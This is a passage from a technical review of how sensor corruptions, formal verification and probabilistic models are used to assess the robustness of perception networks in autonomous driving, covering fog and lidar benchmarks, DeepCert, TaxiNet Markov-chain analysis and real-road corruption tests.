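They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models. The average and the result for snow support this, but the result for fog doesn't. Its correlation of 0.35 means the synthetic scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones ($0.35^2 \approx 0.12$), and pictures of frost laid over the image predicted performance in fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

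Correlation reflects only the order and relative spacing of the models' scores. If three models score 60, 50 and 40 on synthetic fog and 30, 20 and 10 in real fog, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the synthetic test overestimates each model's real-fog score by 30 points. The correlation may also arise because models that are better on clean images tend to score higher on both synthetically corrupted images and images of real weather, even if the corruption resembles nothing in nature. To test for this, researchers could compare only models with similar clean scores, or check whether the drop in score under synthetic corruption predicts the drop in real weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent support.

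For lidar, the data from Abou Haidar and colleagues allow a similar check. One of Robo3D's corruptions imitates a different lidar, and the researchers also tested seven of their SemanticKITTI models on the Paris recordings, which really did come from one:

| Model | Clean SemanticKITTI | Imitated change of lidar | Real change, in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPConv | 62.2 | 53.9 | 22.1 |
| FRNet | 66.0 | 51.1 | 3.4 |
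| HARP-NeXt | 65.1 | 50.6 | 18.8 |
| Cylinder3D | 63.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| Minkowski | 64.3 | 46.1 | 33.3 |
| SPVCNN | 65.3 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| CENet | 62.6 | 45.8 | 2.9 |

FRNet ranked second on the imitation, but it almost stopped working in Paris. Across the seven models, the correlation between the last two columns is about −0.25, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few models. The city, the weather and the labelling changed along with the lidar, so the corruption isn't the only reason for the poor prediction. But a manufacturer that changes its lidar will often change some of those things too.

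A physical test avoids many of these doubts because the camera itself produces the noise, as in the photographs that Yuan and colleagues took at different exposures. Physical tests cost more, however, and cover fewer conditions. A reasonable compromise is to use synthetic corruptions for a first selection, then record enough real fog or darkness to check whether the ranking and the size of the losses hold.

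### Where are the people?

None of these corruptions replaces an adult with a child, or a walking pedestrian with one in a wheelchair. The nearest equivalent is what Li and colleagues call "object noise", the variety of objects' shapes, states and viewing angles. Their tests for it cover only scale, shear (which slants the object), rotation and motion blur.

These four tests are poor substitutes for differences between people. Shrinking a 1.8 m adult to 1.2 m gives a figure with the height of a seven-year-old but a head too small for a child, an adult's stride and an adult's clothes. Rotating someone in the image makes them lean, but it doesn't turn a front view into a side view. Stretching an image can't add a crutch, a long coat or a traffic officer's signal. A detector that passes all four tests could still miss children as often as before.

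A corruption test changes the input but keeps the original label, so it can only reveal errors where that label is still correct. Even with better image editing, it can't represent concept shift, as in the example of the two towns. Testing for concept shift requires new recordings and new labels.

An average score can hide poor performance on people, even when the dataset includes them. SemanticKITTI's average weights 19 classes equally, so the score for one class could fall by 57 points and lower the average by only 3. On clean scans, FRNet had the highest average of the models that Abou Haidar and colleagues compared, 66.0. When they merged the labels into seven broad groups, it scored only 55.6 on the group that contains pedestrians and cyclists, while Minkowski scored 83.5. An mCE calculated from the 19-class average can hide poor performance on people in the same way.

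Engineers could test sensor noise and human variation together by applying the same corruptions to real recordings of different groups of people and reporting each group's miss rate at each corruption level. The rates would probably differ. For example, a child two-thirds as tall as an adult covers about four-ninths as many pixels at the same distance. If a detector averages over the whole figure, the remaining noise is 1.5 times as strong for the child, so the detector may miss children at a noise level where it still detects adults.

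## What can be proved about a model under noise and human variation?

A corruption test checks only the images that testers generate, so a detector that works at two fog levels may still fail at a level between them. Formal verification closes such gaps by proving a statement about every input in a defined region.

The most common statement is **local robustness**. A model $f$ is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if no input within a distance $\delta$ of $x_0$ changes its output:

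$$\|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x_0)$$

For images, the distance is often the largest change in any single pixel value. A verifier translates the network into equations and inequalities, then searches the region for an input with a different output. It proves that no such input exists, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Engineers can retrain the network on counterexamples, as guidance from the University of York suggests.

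A verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), verifying even simple networks is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If each of the 45 hidden units in DeepTake, the takeover predictor, can either pass on its signal or block it, the units can form up to $2^{45}$ patterns, about 35 trillion. Verifiers rule out most patterns without trying them one by one, but image networks have far more units.

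Local robustness also requires only that the output stay the same. If a detector misses the pedestrian in $x_0$, a proof of robustness around $x_0$ shows that it misses the pedestrian throughout the region.

### Why a small pixel distance doesn't describe fog

A tiny change to every pixel value can change a classifier's answer. For example, a very simple classifier takes a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by either 0.1 or −0.1, and outputs "pedestrian" if the sum is above zero. For one image the sum is 0.7. If every value changes by $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by $3{,}072 \times 0.1 \times \delta \approx 307\,\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 0.0023 is enough to change the answer. That is about half a brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

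White haze changes a dark pixel much more than that, but it changes all the pixels in a fixed pattern, by mixing the image with a uniform colour. The total therefore moves in a straight line from 0.7 towards the total for a blank picture. If the blank picture's total is −0.5, the answer doesn't change until haze makes up 58% of the image. A pixel distance large enough to include this haze would also include pictures of entirely different scenes, and no useful classifier gives them all the same answer.

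Blur has the same effect, because at a sharp edge it can change a pixel by nearly half the full brightness range. A change of driver is even harder to describe as a small distance between inputs. DeepTake's inputs include gender and questionnaire scores, and two drivers may differ in most of the inputs. The correct prediction may also differ between drivers, whereas local robustness requires the output to stay the same.

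### Haze, blur and contrast

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, replace the pixel distance with the strength of a realistic change. For haze of colour $C$, each pixel becomes

$$x' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C,$$

where $\epsilon$ runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (a blank one). For blur, $\epsilon$ sets how widely each pixel spreads into its neighbours. For contrast, it sets how much brighter the bright areas become and how much darker the dark ones.

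For each image, DeepCert looks for the perturbation level $\epsilon$ at which the network first gives a wrong answer. The fast version tests the network at a level of 0.5, moves up or down depending on whether the network was right, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. The slow version uses a verifier, Marabou, to check every level from 0 up to a limit. Paterson and colleagues used the slow version only for haze, which suits the verifier because each pixel depends linearly on $\epsilon$.

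Six networks were trained to read seven German speed-limit signs. The best two were 98.8% and 98.4% accurate on clear images, but the second was better when the haze level rose above about 0.7 or the contrast changed. Among the four simpler networks, the one that was most accurate on clear images lost accuracy quickly in haze. It would therefore have been a mistake to choose a network for a foggy region by its accuracy in clear weather.

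Haze hardly affected how the best two networks classified the 50 km/h sign, because both classify a blank picture as a 50 km/h sign. In the thickest fog, they would give that answer for any sign.

The verifier's results for the two smallest networks, A and B, show how little the pixel distance reveals about haze. These are four of the 30 images of 70 km/h signs that Paterson and colleagues checked. Each number is the smallest change that makes the network wrong:

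| Image | Pixel change, A | Pixel change, B | Haze level, A | Haze level, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On image 4, network B withstands three times as much pixel change as network A, but less haze. On image 114, both networks withstand the same amount of pixel change, but A withstands twice as much haze as B.

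Engineers can convert these levels into visibility if the fog is uniform. By the Beer–Lambert law, a sign at distance $R$ has a haze level of $1 - e^{-\alpha R}$, and visibility is roughly $3/\alpha$. If the sign in image 114 were 30 m away, network A would read it until visibility fell to about 150 m, and network B only until about 350 m. An operational design domain can state a visibility limit, but not a limit on pixel distance.

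On all 30 signs, testing and verification put the first error at the same haze level. They disagreed on a picture of a lorry from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Testing put the first error at a haze level of 0.365, but the verifier found one at 0.0723. The network classified the lorry as a car at 0.0723 and 0.15, correctly at 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. The test missed the earlier error because of its search order: after a wrong answer at 0.5, it would have tried 0.25, found a correct answer there, and tested no lower levels.

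The proofs cover only single 32 × 32 images and simple networks, which were 82% to 85% accurate on clear signs and under 50% on CIFAR-10. The haze in them has the same density across the whole image, whereas real fog hides a distant wall more than the sign in front of it.

### Certainty over a region or a bound on the failure rate?

Sensor noise rarely pushes every pixel in the worst direction. Suppose the simple classifier with a total of 0.7 receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels. Most of the 3,072 disturbances cancel, and the total varies with a standard deviation of only

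$$0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.05 \approx 0.28.$$

The answer changes in about 0.6% of frames, although the noise is 22 times the distance that a verifier could prove safe.

For a deep network, engineers usually can't calculate this rate, but they can estimate it by adding random noise to the image $n$ times and counting the errors. If the observed error rate is $\hat p$, the true rate $p$ satisfies

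$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

with a confidence of $1 - \beta$ (Hoeffding's inequality). At 95% confidence, 15,000 noisy copies bring the added margin down to one percentage point. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works for networks that no verifier can handle.

This approach is convenient but proves a weaker statement. A failure rate below 1% still allows failures, and it holds only for the stated noise distribution. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.1, the simple classifier is wrong in 10% of frames instead of 0.6%. The proof for changes below 0.0023 remains valid, but almost every noisy image now lies outside the region it covers.

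Random sampling would probably have caught the lorry error that DeepCert's test missed. If the network was wrong everywhere between 0.0723 and 0.15, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of ten haze levels drawn at random between 0 and 0.365 would have fallen in that range. A random sample would almost certainly miss a failure confined to one level in a million, and finding such a failure would take a verifier.

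Neither calculation covers human variation by itself. Engineers can measure the distribution of noise and simulate it, but they have no formula for generating random new drivers. A statistical bound for drivers therefore requires a random sample of real drivers, with the same sample size limits as any other test.

### Regions of stable takeover predictions

DeepTake came out of Safe-SCAD, a joint project of the University of York, the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University. According to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, the team also applied formal analysis to DeepTake and used the results to design a system that alerts inattentive drivers.

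For driver data, engineers have no natural choice of $\delta$. How much may pupil size change before a different prediction is right? The method from *DeepSafe* takes the regions from the training data instead:

1. A modified version of k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, sorts the labelled readings into clusters whose members share a label.
2. Each cluster defines a region in which the network should always give that label.
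3. A verifier searches the region for a reading with a different prediction, and either proves that there is none or returns one.

A region that fails the full check can still pass a narrower check for what *DeepSafe* calls targeted robustness. For takeover times, the worst mistake is to predict that a slow driver will respond fast. Engineers can use the verifier to rule out only this mistake and accept confusion between "slow" and "medium".

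How useful the result is depends on how much of the input space the verified regions cover, but volume is a misleading measure of coverage. A region that spans half the range of each of 20 inputs fills $0.5^{20}$ of the space, about a millionth. A few such regions may still contain most real readings, because real readings are far from evenly spread. A better measure would be the share of readings from *new* drivers that fall inside the regions. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes how a car would use the regions but does not report their coverage.

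Even full coverage wouldn't make the predictions correct. The labels come from DeepTake's young volunteers, and Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that the simple simulator may have influenced how the volunteers took over. If an older driver produces the same readings but needs three seconds longer to take over, the network's prediction is wrong even though it has been proved stable.

### From predictions to alerts

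Calinescu and colleagues designed a controller that decides when to alert the driver and when to slow the car. It sorts drivers into attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive, based on DeepTake's predictions and the car's speed. They planned for it to lower the driver's level as a precaution when a reading lies outside the verified regions, but this part was still under development in 2021. Drivers who differ from the volunteers would get more alerts, because their readings would lie outside those regions more often.

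To choose the controller's rules, they modelled the driver and the car as a **Markov chain**, a set of states with fixed probabilities or rates of moving from each state to the next. A state records the attention level, which of two alerts are on, and which of two speeds the car is driving at. When the driver is less than fully attentive, the controller can be in any of 16 situations (two attention levels, four combinations of alerts and two speeds) and has eight options in each, which makes

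$$8^{16} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

possible controllers. A search program generated candidates, and a probabilistic model checker calculated the expected nuisance, risk and progress of each over a four-hour drive. After 99 seconds on a small desktop computer, the search returned a set of good compromises, in which less nuisance always comes at the price of more risk or slower progress.

The model checker's arithmetic is exact, but the rates in the chain are estimates, including how quickly drivers lose attention and how quickly each alert restores it. Calinescu and colleagues found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They consider DeepTake's accuracy sufficient because a lane-keeping system can always fall back on stopping the car, but they also say that stopping in a motorway lane should be a last resort.

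DeepDECS, a later method from the project, accounts for the network's errors. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* explains that verification during development measures how uncertain the predictions are, so engineers can design the controller around that uncertainty. While the car is driving, further checks mark each prediction as trustworthy or not, and the controller reacts more cautiously to the doubtful ones.

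### Putting error rates into the loop

A large image network is too complex for a verifier to analyse together with the controller and the vehicle. **Probabilistic abstraction** replaces the network with a table of how often each true state leads to each output. If $C(s, y)$ is the number of recordings made in state $s$ for which the network returned $y$, the estimated rate is

$$\alpha(s, y) = \frac{C(s, y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s, y')}.$$

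The controller $g$ turns each output into an action, and the vehicle's dynamics $f$ turn the state and the action into the next state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is therefore the sum of the rates of all outputs that lead there:

$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y:\, f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s, y)$$

Suppose a car has five frames left to detect a pedestrian and brake, and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each frame. A Markov chain can model this with one state for each number of frames left, plus "braking" and "too late". The probability of reaching "too late" is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$.

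Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, applied the method to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. Watson and colleagues divided the distances and headings into 15 states and added an unsafe state for when the aircraft is more than 8 m off the line or turned by more than 35 degrees.

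They made separate tables for bright and dark images because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The errors in the dark were systematic. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated both position and heading correctly in 499 dark images, but in 621 it estimated that the aircraft was turned to one side. In bright images these counts were 964 and 44.

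Each lighting condition lasts 20 steps, and the chain for two conditions in a row follows from multiplying their matrices. These are the probabilities of reaching the unsafe state:

| Lighting | Aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight | Aircraft starts near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
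| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Both mixed at random | 30.7% | 46.2% |

All of these are worst cases. The stated start has a probability of at least 90%, and the calculation assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous starts.

A designer often doesn't know the order in which conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of error that holds for any order. Suppose that a stretch of driving in any one condition has an error probability of at most $\epsilon$ if the vehicle starts in a certain set of states, and that a vehicle still safe at the end is back in that set. Then the probability of an error in $k$ stretches is at most $1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k$. For bright and dark stretches, they proved this with $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives an upper bound of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. Simulating many random runs takes less computation,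 but they note that it isn't suitable when the probabilities of the different orders are unknown.

Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model racing car that uses lidar. From a good start, it failed in up to 33.8% of runs over four left turns, 6.9% over four right turns and none over four straights. The designer of such a car could allow it on clockwise circuits while still working on left turns. They advise taking the percentages "with a grain of salt", since the chains are coarse models of the real systems.

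### When misses come in runs

Five misses in a row have a probability of 0.00001 only if misses are independent from frame to frame. If the detector instead misses the same 10% of pedestrians in every frame, for instance because they wear dark coats, the probability is 0.1, or 10,000 times as high.

A simple formula covers the cases in between. If $q$ is the probability that another miss follows a miss, and only the last frame matters for the next one, five misses in a row have a probability of $0.1\,q^4$:

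| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

Engineers can estimate $q$ from any labelled video by counting, but a test on separate photographs can't reveal it.

The last row of the TaxiNet table shows how assuming independence affects the estimated risk of a whole system. Each step is randomly bright or dark, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the data, and the risk from a good start is 30.7%. In reality a taxiway stays dark for longer than one step. If half of all runs were entirely bright and half entirely dark, the average risk would be at most 29%, so the random mixture gives about the right average. But it doesn't show that nearly all the danger is in the dark, and that the operator could avoid it by banning the system in those conditions.

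Separate tables for bright and dark account for only one persistent cause of error. Within the dark stretch, the chain still draws a new error at every step from the same table. This assumes, as Watson and colleagues state, that the distribution of outputs depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's state. A shadow that makes the aircraft appear turned to the left in 20 consecutive images would violate this assumption, and the controller would steer the same way each time. Engineers can add such a cause to the chain as a further condition only if they know about it and have recordings of it.

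### A new person or a new sensor

If a garage replaces the camera, a proof of local robustness remains true, but the new images may lie outside the region it covers. A Markov chain proof assumes the old error rates, so its result can become false if those rates change, and the calculation will not show the error.

Small changes in the rates can have large effects. In the five-frame example with independent frames, doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% makes five misses in a row 32 times as likely. With the miss rates that Li and colleagues measured for adults and children, the probability of five misses in a row would be 0.08% for an adult and 1.6% for a child. A chain built on the overall miss rate would give 0.08% for both.

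Part of the uncertainty comes from limited data, and engineers can allow for it by using an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate. If a detector misses 50 of 500 independent pedestrians, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 12%. Using 12% instead of 10% makes the calculated probability of five misses 2.5 times as high. The limit accounts for chance variation among similar pedestrians filmed with the same camera, but not for how the detector performs on wheelchair users if there were none among the 500.

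If engineers know how far the rates can move, they can also bound the change in risk. Suppose that, in every state, the new person or sensor changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most $d$. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $H$ steps then changes by at most $H d$. Over TaxiNet's 40 steps, a change of one percentage point in the rates could change the risk by up to 40 points, so the bound is only useful for very small changes or short manoeuvres.

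For drivers, Calinescu and colleagues propose estimating the rates from each person's driving and designing a new controller when those rates change significantly. They also plan to look for controllers that tolerate some variation between drivers.

Experiments with real vehicles can show whether a model is close enough to reality for its proofs to be useful. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified a neural network that steers a small racing car by lidar, then tested it on the real car. Verification predicted safe driving well in surroundings similar to those they had modelled, but they found patterns of lidar faults that designers would have to account for.

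## Do errors in the model become failures of the vehicle?

A perception model's estimate passes through other software before it affects the wheels. A tracker combines estimates from successive frames, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Each can absorb an error, pass it on late or make it worse, so the size of a perception error alone does not determine whether the vehicle crashes.

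### Between the estimate and the wheels

Many trackers smooth their estimates. Suppose a tracker updates the distance to an obstacle ten times a second, and each new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest reading. This reduces independent noise to a third but doesn't reduce a constant offset. Smoothing also makes the estimate lag four updates, or 0.4 seconds, behind a steady change. In a car travelling at 110 km/h, the tracker would place a stationary obstacle 12 m too far away. Better trackers also estimate speed and extrapolate, which removes most of the lag while the speed stays constant.

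Intermittent detection can cause more trouble than the average detection rate suggests. If a lidar scans five times a second and the detector finds a parked car in 95% of scans, a planner with no memory loses the car about every four seconds, and each time it may start to steer back towards the car. If a tracker keeps objects through one missed scan, the planner loses the car only about every 80 seconds, provided that misses are independent. But if the tracker drops the car after one miss and waits for three detections in a row before reporting it again, each miss hides the car for three scans, or 3.3 m of driving at 20 km/h.

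Steering can correct some errors through feedback, because the car's movement changes the next camera image. Suppose a faulty steering command pushes the car 10 cm to the left at every step. Without feedback, the car would be 1 m off course after ten steps. A controller that corrects half of the visible offset at each step limits the offset to 20 cm. However, if the perception model places the centre of the lane 50 cm too far to the left, the controller steers the car there and keeps it there, because the measured offset is zero.

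Late corrections can amplify an error. Let $e_t$ be the car's offset at step $t$, $k$ the share of the measured offset that the controller corrects, and $d$ the delay in steps:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-d}$$

With $k = 0.8$ and no delay, an offset of 1 m shrinks to 20 cm and then to 4 cm. With a delay of two steps, the controller keeps correcting an offset that is already gone. The car swings from 1 m on one side to 1.56 m on the other, then back to 2.15 m, and the swings keep growing. A gentler controller with $k = 0.5$ is stable at this delay but takes longer to correct a real deviation.

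A network that steers directly from images is also vulnerable to its own errors. If its training images come from a careful driver, few show the road from near the kerb. Once an error has moved the car there, the images differ from the training data even if the camera is working perfectly, so the next steering command is more likely to be wrong.

### When the controller gets false information

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different perception errors affect a simple controller. In the simulation, a car had to cross a street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. The controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. The researchers took the vehicles' positions from the simulator rather than from a learnt perception model, and added ordinary sensor error. In about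 half of the 18,356 runs, they also falsified the information before it reached the controller.

In the unfalsified runs, about 1% of crossings ended in a collision. The table shows how each kind of falsification changed the odds:

| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to no added error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| A region of 40 to 60 degrees is blind | 4.92 |
| All positions are rotated around the car | 2.52 |
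| A vehicle appears that is not there | 2.23 |
| All information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

With this controller, a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. At their top speed, the other vehicles travel 4.4 m in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 m in 0.58 seconds.

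The direction of an error mattered as well as its size. Rotating all positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. A perception score that measures only error size would be the same for both rotations. This result depends on the intersection's layout, where all the traffic came from the left, and it could reverse at another junction.

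Nascimento and colleagues also varied how the errors were spread over time. In "intermittent" simulations, the simulator decided every 14.5 milliseconds whether to add the error, and in "permanent" ones, it decided once for the whole crossing. If the probability of adding an error is the same, the information is wrong for the same share of the time on average, but permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. This fits the earlier calculation for misses that occur several in a row.

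Their second measure, the smallest distance to another vehicle, is harder to trust. It averaged 8.62 m without added errors, and Nascimento and colleagues report that permanent errors reduced it by 1.73 m. But at the error probabilities they used (1% to 50%), only about 18% of the "permanent" runs would have contained any error. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in all of those runs, the average would have dropped by only 1.57 m, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way too. The collision results don't have this problem, since the odds of a collision hardly changed at error probabilities of 1% and 5% and rose to 8.53 times the baseline at 50%.

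### 72 corruptions on one street

Tests that insert simulated errors into a perception model's output leave out how a real sensor, model and car interact. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested that interaction with a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a public street. The street is 450 m long and has three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane. The tests used 41 camera corruptions at five severity levels and 31 lidar corruptions at three.

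The car could drive with either of two systems. The camera system is a network that turns each image directly into a steering command, trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The lidar system works in separate stages that remove the points on the ground, group the remaining points that lie close together, put a box around each group and plan a path around the boxes. The grouping follows a fixed geometric rule, so it is not learnt from training data.

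The tests had three stages:

1. **Recordings.** The researchers corrupted a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. For the camera, they measured how far the corruption changed the network's steering commands. For the lidar, they counted how many of the original detections survived. Both measures use the system's own output on clean data as the reference, not the correct answer.
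2. **The car's hardware.** They replayed recordings on the car's computers to find out which corruptions ran fast enough for live use. The limit was 33 milliseconds per image and 200 milliseconds per scan.
3. **Live driving.** They corrupted the sensor data while the car was driving on them. Each corruption started at its highest level, and they tried lower levels only if the car failed. A failure could be a collision, leaving the road, steering too much or too little in a bend, or steering so erratically that the run could not start.

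The hardware stage ruled out 5 camera corruptions and 11 lidar corruptions, including some of the most realistic ones. Two detailed snow simulations took 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan. For snow, rain and fog, Lambertenghi and colleagues added simpler versions that delete points at random, with distant points more likely to be deleted. Random deletion may make objects flicker more than real fog does, because fog weakens the echoes from a distant object in every scan. The camera's artificial fog was also too slow, so the road tests don't show how fog affects the steering network.

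On the road, the car could finish at the highest level with more than half of the 36 remaining camera corruptions, but with only 4 of the 20 remaining lidar corruptions. Most lidar failures were collisions, whereas camera failures also included wild steering at the start and too much or too little steering in bends.

In each successful lidar run, the system detected an average of at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m. But Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars disappear from the detections and reappear a few frames later during the drives. They suggest that a brief gap can be enough to cause a collision, and that repeated gaps keep the planner from settling on a path. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by, for example, adding a tracker with a longer memory.

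The car could finish a run and still drive poorly. Histogram equalisation, which stretches an image's contrast, never stopped the car from finishing, but it caused the most unsteady steering of any camera corruption. With glass blur at level 2, the car steered fairly smoothly but was on average 1.29 m from its normal path, farther than in any other successful camera test.

### Did the recordings predict the road?

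Errors on recordings gave some indication of failures on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the corruptions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The camera network's steering error on recordings had a correlation of 0.56 with its failure rate on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.61.

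Individual corruptions sometimes behaved very differently in the two settings:

| Corruption | Effect on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur (camera) | steering error of 0.23 | too much steering at levels 3, 4 and 5 |
| Raindrops (camera) | steering error of 0.80 | finished at level 5 |
| Uniform noise (lidar) | 94% of detections kept | collision at the highest level |
| Missing beams (lidar) | 75% of detections kept | collisions at the two higher levels |
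| Random thinning (lidar) | 74% of detections kept | finished at the highest level |

The steering errors are averages of squared angles in radians. Taking the square root gives about 27 degrees of steering-wheel movement for glass blur and 51 degrees for raindrops.

Such reversals arise partly because an average over a recording gives every moment the same weight. The road failures clustered at a few places, such as the bends in the middle of the route. A 20-degree error does little harm on an empty straight if the next image allows the network to correct it, but next to a parked car in a bend there may be no time to correct it. Squaring the errors also removes their sign, so errors that alternate between left and right count as much as errors that all push the car the same way.

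Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst combinations of corruption and level in each setting. For the camera, none of the five combinations with the largest steering error on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rate on the road. For the lidar, two of the five worst combinations for lost detections were also among the five worst for failures.

The camera result understates how useful the recordings were. There were 119 road runs, roughly one for each combination tested, so most failure rates can only be 0% or 100%. About 36 camera combinations failed and would tie for worst, which makes any choice of the worst five largely arbitrary. The four corruptions with the largest average steering error on recordings (snowflakes, image mixing, false colours and blanked-out patches) all made the car fail on the road at three or more levels. The recordings identified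 the worst corruptions fairly well, but they missed failures from some that looked harmless.

Because each test was run only once, chance may also have affected the results. Besides the random thinning in the table, the researchers tested a second way of removing lidar points. It preserved 97% of the detections on recordings but caused collisions at two levels. Random thinning, a similar but harsher corruption, had the opposite result. Repeating each run several times would show how much of this difference comes from the corruptions and how much from small variations between drives.

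The street had no intersections or pedestrian crossings, and the researchers used only one car at one low speed. The camera network had also been trained on the same street, although the training drives were in autumn and the tests were in winter, with different parked cars. The lidar correlation may not hold for learnt detectors, which may fail in different ways from a geometric rule.

### Practising with corrupted images

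Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the steering network further. They added one corrupted copy of every training image, with a randomly chosen corruption and level, and compared the new network with the original in real conditions. Each network drove the full route three times per condition:

| Condition | Original network finished | Network trained on corrupted images finished |
|---|---|---|
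| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four adverse conditions, the new network finished all 12 runs, while the original finished only one. In low sun, two of the original network's runs ended in a collision within the first 14% of the route. The result is especially useful because the mud, water and sunlight were real, although the training corruptions were simple image effects. In normal conditions, the new network also stayed slightly closer to the usual path, averaging 1.02 m from it compared with 1.18 m for the original.

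A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but 12 successes don't show that the new network is safe. Even if the runs were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The runs are probably less informative than independent runs would be, since three drives with mud on the same windscreen resemble each other. The comparison also lacks a network that received the same amount of extra training on clean images, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

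A simulator study suggests that the success would be less complete on a new street. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) describes a similar steering network that also received extra training on corrupted images. The test roads differed from the training roads, and the simulator generated the weather. With the extra training, the success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. In clear weather it rose from 64% to 78%, so the improved network still failed on about a fifth of the roads.

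### Two simulators and a street

The same study tested individual corruptions in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, on ten roads at five levels each. Lambertenghi and colleagues took their camera corruptions from the same software library, which allows a rough comparison with the real car:

| Corruption | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car | Highest level finished on the street, out of 5 |
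|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% | 5 |
| False colours | 24% | 82% | 2 |
| Histogram equalisation | 52% | 74% | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 98% | 2 |
| Blanked-out patches | 84% | 66% | 2 |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% | 5 |

Neither simulator reliably predicted what the real car would do. Snow caused most runs in the Udacity simulator to fail but didn't stop the real car on the street. JPEG compression hardly mattered in the Donkey Car simulator, yet the real car steered too far at the three highest levels.

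*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* attributes the disagreement between the simulators mainly to how they move the car. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from the commands. But each simulator also had its own trained network, and the network used on the street was different from both. Running one network in both simulators would help separate the network's weaknesses from those of the simulated car.

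A later version of the software addresses some of the limitations of testing single images. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) adds raindrops that stick to the simulated lens and slide across it over many frames, so they cover part of the road for longer than noise generated independently for each frame. The software can also search for dangerous combinations of road and corruption. It varies the number of turns, the curvature of the road, and the type and level of corruption, and uses the simulation results to choose the next tests. By default, a search runs up to 7,500 simulations of 30 seconds each.

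The search requires the corruptions to be ranked by harmfulness, and Leonhard and colleagues ranked them using 2,450 runs in Udacity and Donkey Car. Results differ between the two simulators and between simulation and the street, so engineers with a different car should establish their own ranking first. The highest severity level has a clearer meaning than in many benchmarks because it is set just below the point where three people could no longer tell from the image how to drive. A human should therefore be able to drive at every level, but the levels don't correspond to measured amounts of rain or snow.

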